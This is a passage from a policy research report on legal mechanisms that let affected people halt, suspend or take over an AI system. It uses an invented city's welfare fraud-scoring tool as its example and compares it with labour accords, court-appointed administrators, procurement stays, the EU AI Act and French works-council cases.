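1. An inspector who is independent of the brands, unions and factories finds a severe and imminent danger, and immediately informs the factory, its worker representatives and the unions.
2. The brands that buy from the factory must ensure that the owner evacuates the building, and production for them stops until the building is safe.
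3. If the owner refuses, the brands send a notice and then a warning. If neither works, they must stop buying from the factory.
4. If a brand doesn't do its part, the unions can take it to a steering committee. Unions and brands have equal numbers of seats, and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, provides a neutral chair. The committee must decide within 21 days.
5. Either side can appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result.

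By March 2022 the programme had inspected, or scheduled for inspection, more than 2,300 factories, and its inspectors had required the evacuation of 81 factory buildings, according to the International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022). In over 200 factories, owners had to lighten the load on the building at once, for example by emptying water tanks, but could keep at least part of it working. Another 204 factories were barred from supplying the brands for at least 18 months, some only because they shared an owner with an offender.

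Workers had filed 1,753 health and safety complaints, and the programme had closed all but 130, though closed complaints were not necessarily successful. The evacuations were for imminent dangers. Almost nine years after Rana Plaza, inspectors had not yet verified a working fire-suppression system in 832 factories.

In 2016 the two union federations brought arbitration cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs in time. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims. Both brands settled within five months, before a hearing planned for March 2018. The tribunal kept their names secret.

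One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a case brought by unions, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). When the unions, whose lawyers worked for free, filed the case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished the required repairs. A year later, one factory had gone from completing about 50% of its repairs to more than 90%, but many others were still near 50%.

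Croucher, Houssart and colleagues (2018) argue that the Accord's legal basis was the crucial part of its success. The arbitrations only partly support this, because neither produced a ruling on what the brands owed. But a brand that could have ignored a voluntary code paid millions of dollars rather than defend itself at a hearing.

Brands had to make their suppliers keep paying workers for up to six months while a factory closed for repairs, but some owners refused. The Independent's *Demands for safer factories behind thousands of job losses in Bangladesh* reports that Softex dismissed 3,500 people after inspectors asked it to evacuate, and that 2,500 workers at a neighbouring factory that closed temporarily also went without compensation. Clean Clothes Campaign (2014), a labour-rights group that supports the Accord, criticised the brands for not making sure that owners paid.

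Factory owners fought the Accord in the Bangladeshi courts, and the government threatened to shut it down. In 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Unions had held half the votes on the Accord's committee, but they have only a third of the power on the council's board, where factory owners also sit.

Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two allied organisations, reports that the council barred 24 factories from supplying the brands in 2021 but only five in the first ten months of 2024. The drop could mean that factories had become safer, although the council had also added a grace period for factories that missed their deadlines. The shipping records are stronger evidence of weak enforcement. Of the 57 factories barred by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least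 13 were still shipping to brands that had signed the Accord.

In September 2026 the programme still covered 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. It remains legally binding on the brands. But the memo's evidence suggests that a halting power can weaken considerably if the people it is meant to stop gain a say in how others use it, even while the contract behind it stays in force.

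### The Fair Food Program

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, built a similar system for tomatoes. It signs binding agreements with supermarkets and restaurant chains, which promise to buy only from farms that follow a code of conduct. The buyers also pay a small premium per pound, which the farms pass on to their workers.

A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, handles workers' complaints and checks whether farms follow the code. A farm that falls short cannot sell to any participating buyer until it complies (Fair Food Program, 2018). The farm must also pass another audit before it can return, according to an email from the Coalition of Immokalee Workers.

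For some years the buyers' promises had little effect. By 2010 the coalition had agreements with nearly a dozen large buyers, but Florida's tomato growers refused to cooperate, according to the Fair Food Program (2024). Refusing became more expensive as more of their customers signed, and the growers gave in late that year. The Fair Food Program (2021) reported that by 2021, 14 buyers were participating and growers of over 90% of Florida's tomatoes had accepted the code.

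Walmart is one of those buyers. Foreign factory workers could not enforce Walmart's own supplier code against it, but by signing with the coalition, it accepted a duty to stop buying from farms that mistreat their workers.

Suspensions have been rare and short. The trade-press article *Fair Food Program releases 2017 annual report* reports that seven growers were suspended, none for more than one 90-day period. Four wanted to return, and the council helped all four to meet the code again. On nearly 85% of farms, auditors found no sign of retaliation against workers who complained; they could not say this of the other farms. The figures come from the programme itself, but a short suspension that ends in compliance is what a well-designed stop should produce.

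### Developers and their neighbours

In American cities, developers sometimes sign community benefits agreements, which promise neighbourhood groups local jobs or cheap housing in return for supporting a project that needs public approval. In 2001 a coalition of residents and unions in Los Angeles won such an agreement from the developer of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena. The city's redevelopment agency included the promises in its own agreement with the developer, so both the coalition and the agency could enforce them. The developer later paid for parks and affordable housing without a court order.

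In 2005 eight groups in Brooklyn signed an agreement with the developer of Atlantic Yards, a plan for apartment towers and a basketball arena. Several of the groups received money from the developer. The agreement called for an independent monitor, but the developer never appointed one, and the groups did not sue. The arena opened in 2012, before the developer had finished any of the promised affordable apartments. Other residents had not signed the agreement, so they were poorly placed to enforce it.

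### What the benefits-scoring clause still lacks

These agreements differ too much for a clean comparison. The Accord, for instance, followed a disaster that put the brands under unusual public pressure. Still, the strongest wording did not lead to the most stops. Millions of people hold rights under the data-transfer contract but have made little visible use of them. In Bangladesh and Florida, an organisation with staff held the power, and inspectors already on site gathered the evidence.

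Fast enforcement also depended on those inspectors. Under the Accord, an evacuation could begin as soon as an engineer found cracked beams, while the unions' arbitrations took more than a year to settle. The clause drafted for the invented city also relies on an auditor, so the Claimants' Association would need a court only if the city or vendor ignored a bad audit result.

The clause provides weaker funding, because the Association can recover its legal costs only after it wins. The Accord made the brands pay for the inspectors and the steering committee in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. The city could likewise require the vendor to pay a fixed percentage of the contract price into a fund for the audits and the Association's legal advice. Someone other than the vendor or the city would have to control the fund, or the Association could end up as dependent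 as the Brooklyn groups.

The clause also lacks the pressure of many buyers acting together. A factory that refused repairs in Bangladesh risked losing all of the Accord's brands at once, while a vendor that loses one city can still sell to others. Claimants' associations could try to sign a joint agreement with, say, 20 cities that use the same system. Each city would promise to switch off automatic freezes if the auditor found too many wrong flags in any one of the cities, unless the vendor could show that the fault was limited to that city.

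Twenty cities would have no obvious reason to sign. The farmworkers could campaign among shoppers, who can take their money elsewhere. Welfare claimants have no comparable leverage over a city, so they would probably need the support of other voters or a law requiring cities to join.

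## Could affected people take over the running of a system instead of switching it off?

If the invented city switched off its fraud system, it would still have to check claims. If it had cut its investigators when it bought the software, it might check claims slowly, or hardly at all. A step-in right addresses this problem by letting its holder take over the running of a service when the operator fails, so that the service keeps going. Banks routinely bargain for such rights. Tenants, flat owners and prisoners have obtained something similar through statutes and courts.

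### How lenders step in

Step-in rights are standard in project finance, where lenders rely on a single project's income for repayment. Under the UK's private finance initiative (PFI), for example, a company would borrow money to build a hospital, and a public authority would then pay the company for decades to maintain it. That income would stop if the authority ended the contract, so the lenders signed a direct agreement with the authority that gave them a chance to step in and rescue the project before the authority ended the contract.

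The PFI Centre of Excellence's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024), official guidance for British public bodies, describes the usual sequence.

1. The company breaks the contract, and the authority issues a termination notice. The lenders also learn what the company owes.
2. The lenders have a fixed time, often 90 days, to decide what to do. The authority cannot end the contract in the meantime.
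3. The lenders may step in by appointing a representative to take the company's place, or they may transfer the contract to another company. Either way, somebody has to put the fault right, often with new money from the lenders.
4. If the rescue works, the contract continues. If it fails, the lenders can step out again and the contract ends.
5. The authority then has perhaps 15 days to decide whether to take over the company's contracts with the firms that do the actual work, such as cleaning and repairs.

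Anyone who steps into a contract also takes on its unpaid debts. If the hospital company owes its cleaning firm £400,000, an authority that takes over the cleaning contract owes the firm that money. According to the guidance, authorities often cannot or will not step in, partly because of these debts and because the lenders' rights come first.

Direct agreements protect loans. The hospital's patients cannot invoke them, and the waiting period can keep a failing operator in place for three more months. If an AI vendor's lenders obtained the same promise from the city, claimants with a contractual right to end the contract might also have to wait.

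### Tenants who replace their landlord

Tenants are not complete outsiders, since they have a lease with their landlord, but the lease does not let them replace him. In New York City, Article 7A of a state property statute gives them a way to seek this in court. If dangerous conditions have lasted at least five days, one third of a building's tenants, or the city's housing department, can ask a judge to appoint an administrator to run the building, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Article 7A Proceedings*. Article 7-C extends the procedure to the rest of the state.

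The administrator collects the rents and uses them for repairs. Section 778 of the statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Appointment of administrator*, gives her 30 days to file a plan with dates for restoring essential services and removing hazards. She must spend the rents on the repairs the judge ordered before almost anything else except running costs such as fuel and insurance. Her fee comes next, then the building's debts to the city, and the owner gets whatever is left.

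The statute also largely solves the debt problem that deters British authorities. The owner, not the administrator personally, remains liable for injuries caused by the state of the building. The city can lend the administrator money for larger repairs, and the owner must repay it because the loan becomes a charge on his building.

The procedure is used less than it was. In 2003 administrators ran 123 buildings with 1,794 flats, according to the Independent Budget Office's *Review of the Department of Housing Preservation and Development’s Article 7A Program*. Tenants had started about 60% of cases. In about half of all cases, judges let the landlord promise repairs instead of appointing an administrator. By the 2023 financial year the programme covered 26 buildings with 200 flats, according to the housing department's list, *FY23 7A Administrator Program* (2024).

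A stronger property market may explain part of the decline, because it gives landlords more reason to maintain their buildings and to fight an appointment. When an owner sells, judges usually give the new owner a chance to do the repairs.

There is little evidence on how the buildings fared. The Independent Budget Office heard that they were typically in better shape after some time under an administrator, but it found no data on whether administrators achieved more than landlords' promises did. It was often difficult for a building to leave the programme. Rent spent on repairs could not pay property tax, so tax debts grew and put off buyers. One experienced administrator could remember only two buildings that had gone back to their landlords. In one, the landlord eventually evicted all the original tenants and raised the rents. In the other, maintenance declined and the tenants stopped paying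 rent again. One building on the 2023 list had been in the programme since May 2010.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, wants to use Article 7A "aggressively", according to The Real Deal's *Mamdani reveals his “bad landlord” playbook* (2026). Since August 2026, the housing court has assigned a judge to the most hazardous cases on the day of filing, and the parties must appear within five days of receiving the papers (the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Applauds Launch of Housing Court Fast Track* (2026)). This speeds up the first hearing, but judges can still accept a landlord's promise. ABC7 New York's *Bronx tenants seek court oversight of building* (2026) reported that in September, tenants of a Bronx building with more than 100 reported violations were asking a court to take control of it.

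### Flat owners who need no complaint

In England and Wales, most flat owners are leaseholders, who own their flat for a long but limited period. A landlord owns the building, often chooses who manages it and bills the leaseholders for the management. Under the Commonhold and Leasehold Reform Act 2002, leaseholders can take over the management without proving that the landlord has done anything wrong. They set up a company, sign up the owners of at least half the flats as members and serve a notice on the landlord, who can contest the claim before a tribunal.

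The procedure has been harder in practice. Successful claims took between a few weeks and four years and cost from £1,000 to £15,000, according to the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms. Landlords used small mistakes in the paperwork to block or delay valid claims. Since March 2025, leaseholders no longer have to pay the landlord's legal fees in most cases, and buildings with up to 50% commercial space can qualify, up from 25% (LEASE's *Government announces Right to Manage changes* (2025)).

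In 2014 the competition authority estimated that there were 4,500 RTM companies. The Leasehold Knowledge Partnership, a campaign group, cites this figure as a sign of low uptake. *How Many RTM Companies Exist*, on the commercial website Brocade, puts the number of active companies at 12,338 in March 2026. Some of them may never have taken over a building, but even 4,500 is far more than the number of buildings under Article 7A.

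The best account of what happens after leaseholders take over the management of their building is a survey that closed in April 2019, analysed in the Law Commission's *Leasehold home ownership* (2020). The survey is small and unrepresentative. It had 150 respondents, and fewer than 30 answered most of the questions about the period after a takeover. Of the 27 who answered a question about insurance, 19 said it had become cheaper. But 19 of 29 reported difficulties since taking over, and 18 of 26 reported trouble getting the building's unspent service charges from the landlord.

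Half of those who answered had struggled to get the records they needed. One group received "a small cardboard box with random documents in it", and its accountants had to start from scratch. The group then discovered that the previous managers had not paid the insurance for a year.

Leaseholders can manage their own building because they bear most of the consequences if they manage it badly. Welfare claimants could not sensibly decide their own claims, so the court-appointed administrator in Article 7A is a better model for a benefits system than leaseholder management.

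### A court takes over prison medicine

California's prisoners had no contract for their medical care. They sued the state in 2001 under the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and in 2002 the state agreed to reforms but failed to carry them out. In October 2005 a federal judge, Thelton Henderson, found that on average a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days. He decided to put the service into receivership, in which a court hands control of an organisation or property to a person it chooses.

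From April 2006 the receiver held the prison chief's powers over medical care, including hiring, budgets and contracts, and the state had to pay. He could also ask the judge to set aside state laws that stood in his way, and did so to raise the pay of doctors and nurses.

Care improved slowly. In 2007 there was still a preventable or possibly preventable death every five to six days, although this is a broader measure than Henderson's. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that overcrowding was the main cause of the poor care. The receiver could not reduce the number of prisoners, so a separate court order was needed to make the state do it. The state did not regain control of medical care at any prison until 2015.

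The prisoners' case shows that people without a contract can obtain a takeover, but the prisoners succeeded only after they had proved a constitutional violation and the state had failed to fix it. It also shows that a receiver can achieve only so much if she doesn't control the cause of the problem.

### What would a substitute operator of an AI system need?

An administrator could try to run the AI model herself or take over only the decisions that people make with its output, and the two tasks require different things.

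| Item | Who usually holds it | Needed to run the model? | Needed to return decisions to staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the output) | Vendor | Yes, unless the vendor keeps hosting it | No |
| Access credentials for a hosted model | Deployer, but the vendor can cancel them | Yes, if the vendor hosts it | No |
| Logs of past inputs and outputs | Vendor, deployer or both | Yes, to check for errors | Yes, to find the people affected |
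| The human process: staff, rules and the power to act on a score | Deployer | No | Yes |

Many vendors host their models on computers they control, and customers send in data and receive results through an interface. An administrator with the city's password could use such a model, but the vendor could change it or cut her off. If the vendor rents the model from a larger AI company, the vendor has no weights to give her. If the city runs a copy on its own computers, the administrator could take over that copy, provided the licence allowed it.

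Software customers often protect themselves through source-code escrow. The vendor deposits a copy of its code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For an AI system, the deposit would also have to include the model's weights, the settings and the steps that prepare the data, because the code alone reveals little about how the model scores people. The deposit would need regular updates, and the customer would need staff and computers to run the system.

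Some escrow agents cover hosted software by holding the login details and instructions for the vendor's cloud account. This works only while the cloud company keeps the account open, and it cannot supply a model that the vendor rents from another company.

Escrow also addresses a different problem. The agent releases the deposit when the vendor fails its customer, but the claimants object that the city and the vendor both carry on as before. The contract could make a bad audit grounds for release and name the Claimants' Association as a third-party beneficiary, but the Association would then own a copy of a fraud model that was wrong 30% of the time.

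The claimants would gain more from control of the decision process than from control of the vendor's software. The software only produces flags, and a city rule turns each flag into a six-week freeze. An administrator with authority over the city's benefits office could change that rule without changing the model.

This approach works only if the process includes a separate step done by a person, or if one could be added. A landlord who stops using a scoring tool can read the rental applications himself. A driverless car has no such step, so an administrator who took over Waymo's Austin fleet without its software could only take the cars out of service.

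### An administrator for the benefits-scoring example

Article 7A covers only housing, so the claimants would need a similar statute, a clause in the city's contract or a court willing to order a receivership. A statute could let the court act if an audit found that at least ten out of 50 flags were wrong and the city had not ended the automatic freezes within a month.

A takeover power should not copy the rule that one third of those affected must sign the petition. About 275 people have frozen payments at any one time, so organisers would need about 92 signatures, and only the city knows who these people are. Leaseholders had the same difficulty finding their neighbours. One survey respondent complained that the building's owner or manager "hid behind GDPR rules", the EU's data-protection law, to avoid handing over contact details. Instead, the Claimants' Association should be able to apply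 in its own name.

On her first day, the administrator would order the benefits office to restart the frozen payments, pay the arrears and stop freezing anyone's payments because of a flag alone. For this she would need the payment records and a list of everyone flagged. She would also order the city and the vendor to preserve their logs, so that she was not left without usable records.

The flags would then go to human staff. If each case took four hours, 200 flags a month would need 800 hours, or about six full-time caseworkers. The existing 275 cases would take another 1,100 hours. Like a New York administrator, she would have 30 days to give the court a plan and timetable for finding those staff. The city would keep paying people until staff had checked their cases, even though some of them were not entitled to the money. This is one of the costs of any mistaken stop.

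Staff who know that a computer has flagged a claimant may simply agree with it. The administrator could guard against this by mixing in 50 unflagged cases a month without telling staff which were which. That would add 200 hours, but it would show how often staff wrongly accused people the software had not flagged.

Money could be the hardest part, because an Article 7A administrator has the rents to spend, but a fraud-detection system earns nothing she could collect. The closest substitute is the vendor's monthly fee. Under the city's contract, the fee would have to stop, or go towards the caseworkers, while an administrator is in charge. Otherwise the city would pay for both the software and the people doing its work.

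The court should set the conditions for the administrator's departure at the start, since some New York buildings have stayed under administrators for more than a decade. It could require two audits in a row, each finding fewer than ten wrong decisions out of 50, whether software or staff made them. A process that was wrong 10% of the time would pass both audits about 95% of the time, while one that was still wrong 30% of the time would pass both about once in 600 attempts.

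## Can a system be suspended automatically, before harm has been proved?

The claimants would get an administrator only after going to court with a bad audit, and in the meantime the invented city would freeze another 200 people's payments every month. It is faster to pause the system first and argue about it afterwards, which the law does in two ways. A suspension trigger is a defined event, such as a bad audit, that obliges the operator to pause. An automatic stay is a pause that begins when somebody files a challenge, before anyone has ruled on it.

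American stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Nobody has to show that the fall is unjustified or has hurt anyone, and trading resumes without anyone's permission. In March 2020, trading stopped this way four times in eight trading days.

A trigger like this works because everyone can see the index, but people affected by an AI system usually cannot see its error rate. An automatic stay suits them better in that respect because it needs only a complaint made in time, though it also stops the system when the complaint is unfounded.

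### Who decides under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains several duties to stop or correct a high-risk system. Unlike the stock-exchange rule, none of them takes effect automatically, because someone must first judge that there is a problem.

| Article | What sets it off | Who judges that | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Vendor | Vendor immediately corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it |
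| 26(5) | Reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployer | Deployer suspends use and informs the vendor and the authority |
| 73 | A serious incident | Vendor, often after a report from the deployer | Vendor reports it, usually within 15 days; the authority then has seven days to act |
| 79 | A breach of the Act, found when evaluating a system that may be dangerous | Market surveillance authority | Operator corrects, withdraws or recalls it within 15 working days at most |

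The deployer's duty in Article 26(5) comes closest to a suspension before proof of harm, because it applies if the system "may" present a risk. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. If the city's own check found that 30% of flags were wrong, it would probably have to suspend the system, since each wrong flag takes away six weeks of somebody's income. A city that wanted to keep the system could reply that a flag is only a suspicion and that every fraud check catches some innocent people, and the city itself would be the first to decide whether that reply was good enough.

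The city might never reach that point. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the vendor's instructions. If those instructions only cover whether the software is running properly, the city could follow them for years without learning how many of the system's flags are wrong.

Article 73 usually applies after harm has occurred. It covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of freezes that fell mainly on one ethnic group could qualify, but it is less clear that an ordinary mistaken freeze would.

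Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system dangerous must evaluate it, but the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. If the authority finds a breach and demands a correction, the operator has at most 15 working days to make it. If the operator does not correct the breach in time, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system in its own country. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object.

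Under the Act, a claimant can influence this process only through her right to complain. She could also take her case to a national body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. If the documentation doesn't settle whether rights have been infringed, that body can ask the authority to test the system. This may be her best way to get an error rate measured, but both the rights body and the authority would have to agree that her complaint deserves the effort.

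The EU postponed the duties in Articles 20 and 26, among others, to December 2027 for systems like the city's. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An authority can already use Article 79, but it will find few breaches to act on until the postponed duties apply. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That changes which officials decide in some cases, but it gives affected people no power to decide.

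### How a losing bidder freezes a federal contract

In American federal procurement, an outsider can already trigger an automatic stay. A company that loses a competition for a government contract has no contract with the agency, but if it thinks the agency broke the rules, it can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. If the company files quickly, its protest automatically suspends the winner's work.

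1. The company protests within 10 days of the award, or within 5 days of the date the agency offered for a required debriefing (a meeting to explain the decision), whichever is later. For military purchases, *Protests to GAO*, part of the defence department's procurement rules, applies the five-day limit even if the company turned the offered date down.
2. GAO notifies the agency within one day. The notice must reach the agency before the deadline, so a company that protests on the last afternoon may be too late.
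3. The agency must immediately tell the winner to stop work. GAO has not yet considered whether the protest is any good.
4. The agency has 30 days to send GAO a full report, with all the relevant documents, under the U.S. Code's *Review of protests; effect on contracts pending decision*.
5. GAO decides within 100 days of the protest. If it dismisses the case earlier, the stay ends.

The fourth step would be particularly valuable to welfare claimants. When a bidder protests, it knows little about how the agency compared the bids. The protest forces the agency to hand over the file, although the bidder's lawyers may have to keep parts of it confidential. Unlike the bidder, which gets a pause before it sees the evidence, claimants in the invented city would need evidence to get one.

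The agency can override the stay. If the company protests before the award, the agency may go ahead only if it finds in writing that "urgent and compelling circumstances" do not allow it to wait, and only if it is likely to award the contract within 30 days of that finding (PocketLaw's *Review of protests; effect on contracts pending decision*). Once the contract exists, the agency may instead rely on an easier ground, that continuing the work is in the best interests of the United States.

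GAO does not rule on overrides, but the protester can challenge one in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, a route that the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* (2011) covers. The court also enforces the stay itself. In one case, the government argued that the rule did not apply to a purchase by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security checks. The court held that it did, and that the TSA had to keep the work on hold until GAO decided the protest or the TSA sought to override the stay.

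### Does the stay invite weak complaints?

A protest to GAO can stop work on a contract for more than three months. GAO received 1,688 cases in the 2025 financial year, nearly all of them protests, and upheld 53 (14%) of the 380 it decided on the merits (GAO, 2025). But protesters obtained some relief from the agency in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies changed course before GAO had ruled. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) describes this as one of the year's notable results.

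The 52% is hard to interpret. Agencies may have reviewed their files and found real mistakes, or they may have conceded quickly to avoid a 100-day halt. GAO says that agencies do not have to report why they gave way, so its figures cannot separate the two explanations. In the second case, the stay would be giving protesters bargaining power, which a city would fear if claimants could obtain a stay.

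*Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' bid protest filings have fallen by 39% since 2016. Protesting costs a company money and may annoy a customer it hopes to win work from later. Both deterrents would be weaker for welfare claimants, so these figures are only weak evidence of how often claimants would file.

An Air Force contract for portable satellite terminals shows the value of the stay. The Air Force required the equipment to be certified by the time bidders submitted their bids. ATP Gov offered certified terminals for about $300 million, but the Air Force chose iGov, which offered terminals for about $180 million and still had to get the modified equipment certified. ATP protested but did not get the stay because it missed the deadline of five days after its debriefing, and iGov started work.

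GAO upheld the protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force evaluate the bids again or rewrite its requirements and start over. The Air Force refused. iGov had been working for months, so replacing it would be slow and expensive, and the Air Force said the effect on national security would be unacceptable. It offered only to pay ATP's costs of filing and pursuing the protest. GAO concluded that ATP had no effective relief, even though it had won its protest. GAO also criticized the Air Force for letting the work continue for more than a month after the decision before objecting to the remedy.

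This was the only such refusal in the 2025 financial year, and GAO reported none in 2026, so agencies nearly always follow its recommendations. Still, ATP's experience suggests that if claimants had to wait for a ruling while the city reorganised its benefits office around the software, the city could say by the time they won that it no longer had the staff to work without it.

A stay can also last longer if the decision-maker stops work. A government shutdown closed GAO's protest office for 43 days from 1 October 2025, with 249 cases pending. GAO extended its deadlines by up to 43 days, so a protest that would normally take no more than 100 days could take 143. It finished every case within the longer limit. Six extra weeks might be hard for a city waiting to restart a payment system.

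The people affected by a purchase cannot do any of this. GAO hears protests only from an "interested party", usually an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. The same restriction applies to protests made to the agency itself, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Bid Protests*. If a federal agency bought the fraud system, a rival vendor could freeze the contract by arguing that the agency had misjudged the prices, but a claimant who knew that 30% of the flags were wrong could not. The rival's aim would be to sell its own software, which might be no more accurate.

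### The European standstill

An EU directive on procurement remedies requires a pause before a public body signs a contract. The body must tell the losing bidders the reasons for its choice and then wait. This standstill period lasts at least 10 days if the body notifies them electronically. If a bidder applies for a review in that time, the body may not sign until the reviewing court or tribunal has ruled, either on the case itself or on whether to keep the pause in place. If it signs anyway, the court or tribunal can in serious cases declare the contract ineffective. Once a contract has been lawfully signed, a losing bidder can usually claim only damages.

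A pause before signing causes little disruption, because nobody depends on the new system yet and the staff who did the work before are still there. The American stay can also halt work that has begun, but its deadline is almost as short. Both deadlines would be nearly useless to a welfare claimant. Ten days after the city chooses a vendor, the software has not flagged anybody, and the people it will flag do not know they will be affected. A stay for claimants would need a deadline that runs from when the city begins to use the system, or when it publishes results that give cause for concern.

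An automatic suspension can give little protection if judges often lift it, as they did in England. Under the procurement regulations that applied until 2025, a bidder's lawsuit stopped a public body from signing the contract until a judge lifted the suspension. Judges often did so, reasoning that the bidder had only lost money, which a court could give back later if the bidder won. That reasoning is fair for a company that missed out on a contract, but it would be much weaker against someone who could be evicted while she waits for her case to be heard.

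### Choosing the number that stops the system

A trigger based on a count would give the claimants a firmer test than the AI Act's "reason to think". For example, the city's contract could require the independent auditor to check 50 random flags every month instead of every three months, and require the city to end the automatic freezes whenever ten or more were wrong.

The rule can go wrong in two ways. It can stop a system that meets the vendor's promise of 10%, or it can miss one that is as bad as the claimants believe. If each flag has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that at least ten out of 50 are wrong is

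$$P = \sum_{k=10}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{50-k}$$

Each term in the sum is the chance of finding exactly *k* wrong flags. When *p* is 10%, the total is 2.5%, the same as for a quarterly audit, but checking 12 times a year instead of four raises the chance of at least one false stop in a year to about 26%. When *p* is 30%, each monthly check misses the problem about 4% of the time.

Moving the threshold makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common.

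| Wrong flags (out of 50) that stop the freezes | False stop in a given month, if 10% are wrong | At least one false stop in a year, if 10% are wrong | Missed in a given month, if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.2% | 79% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 26% | 4.0% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 4% | 13.9% |
| 14 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 32.8% |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. In a month with a false stop, the city must keep paying about 180 people whom the software flagged correctly until staff have checked them, though it can try to recover that money later. In a month with a missed problem, the city freezes the payments of about 60 people who did nothing wrong, and some of the damage, such as an eviction, is permanent. This is a reason to set a low threshold, but at eight the city would have to stop a good system in about four years out of five, and its officials would soon ask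 the council to repeal the rule. Ten seems a reasonable compromise for a sample of this size.

Enlarging the sample would work better than any adjustment to the threshold. If the auditor checked 100 flags a month and the limit were 20, the chance of a false stop would fall to about 0.2% a month, or about one false stop every 40 years, and the chance of missing a 30% error rate would fall to about 0.9%. At four hours a case, the extra 50 checks would take 200 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time caseworkers.

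The rule is much less decisive when the error rate is in between. If 20% of flags are wrong, twice what the vendor promised, a monthly check of 50 flags with a threshold of ten has only about a 56% chance of stopping the freezes. Over three monthly checks, the chance rises to about 91%. Monthly checks also limit the harm from very bad systems. With a check every three months, a system that is wrong 30% of the time could freeze about 180 innocent people's payments before the first result.

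**What counts as a wrong flag?** The calculations assume that the auditor checks each case from the beginning. A city could report a much lower error rate by counting a flag as wrong only when the claimant has won an appeal. If 30% of flags were wrong but only one in four wrongly flagged people appealed and won, the official error rate would be 7.5%, and the system would appear better than the vendor had promised. The contract should therefore define an error by what the evidence shows about the claimant, whether or not she appealed.

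During a suspension, staff would still use the system's flags as leads. The auditor could check these new cases, which would let the city show that the problem was over. A system that really is wrong only 10% of the time would pass the next month's check about 97.5% of the time, so most false stops would last a month.

### A stay for claimants

The city could also adopt a version of the bid-protest rule to cover the period before the auditor has results. The city would have to publish a notice when it introduced the system or changed it substantially, and the Claimants' Association would have 60 days from the first flags to file a challenge. The automatic freezes would stop as soon as the city received the challenge. The city would have 30 days to hand over its error records, and an independent tribunal would have 100 days to decide.

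In 100 days the system would produce about 660 flags. If the vendor is right about the error rate, the stay would leave the city paying about 590 people whom it had good reason to investigate, at least until staff reached their cases. If the claimants are right, the stay would prevent about 200 wrongful freezes. Nobody would know at the start which side was right, which is the strongest argument for also giving the Association access to the records. A tribunal could order a sample of 50 in the first month and use the result to end a weak case early.

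The rule would need limits, since anyone who can renew a stay indefinitely has a permanent veto. The Association could have one stay for each version of the system, and the tribunal could dismiss a challenge that gave no specific grounds. The city would probably insist on an override like the American one. It would be harder for the city to use the override routinely if it had to publish its reasons and the Association could challenge them in court.

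Some American welfare programmes already offer individuals a narrower stay. Under the federal rules for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, someone who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect normally keeps her benefits until the hearing is over. If she loses, the state may be able to recover the cost. Under the same rule, a flagged claimant in the invented city could stop the freeze by appealing within a short notice period.

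This would be easier to introduce than a stay of the whole system, because each claimant pauses only the decision about herself. But it protects only those who open the letter, understand it and reply in time, and the people least able to do so are often those who can least afford to miss six weeks' payments. Somebody else would need the power to order the pause for them, as elected safety representatives in some workplaces can order a pause for their colleagues.

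## How have workers' representatives stopped AI tools?

Employees are not party to the contract when their employer buys an AI tool, but in several countries the law gives their elected representatives a say before the tool goes into use. These representatives usually sit on a works council, which the employer must inform and consult about major changes. In Germany and some other countries, the employer also needs the council's agreement to certain changes. Works councils have these rights by statute, whatever the software contract says, while the unions behind the Bangladesh Accord had to bargain for their power to stop work.

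Workers' representatives have tested legal powers to stop AI tools more often than any other group that is not a party to the software contract. Since February 2025, French judges have halted tools at an insurer, a magazine publisher, a broadcaster and a software company. The employees did not have to prove in any of these cases that the tools worked badly.

### The French right to be asked first

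In French companies with at least 50 employees, the works council must give an opinion on new technology before the employer introduces it. The employer may not go ahead during the consultation, according to the law firm Flichy Grangé's summary, *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). If the employer does not consult the council, the introduction can be stopped.

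1. The council asks for a consultation, and the employer refuses or starts using the tool before the consultation is over.
2. The council sues in urgent proceedings. The judge can act against an obviously unlawful situation even if the employer has a serious counterargument.
3. The judge orders the employer to consult and suspends the tool in the meantime. A penalty payment for each day of disobedience usually backs the order.
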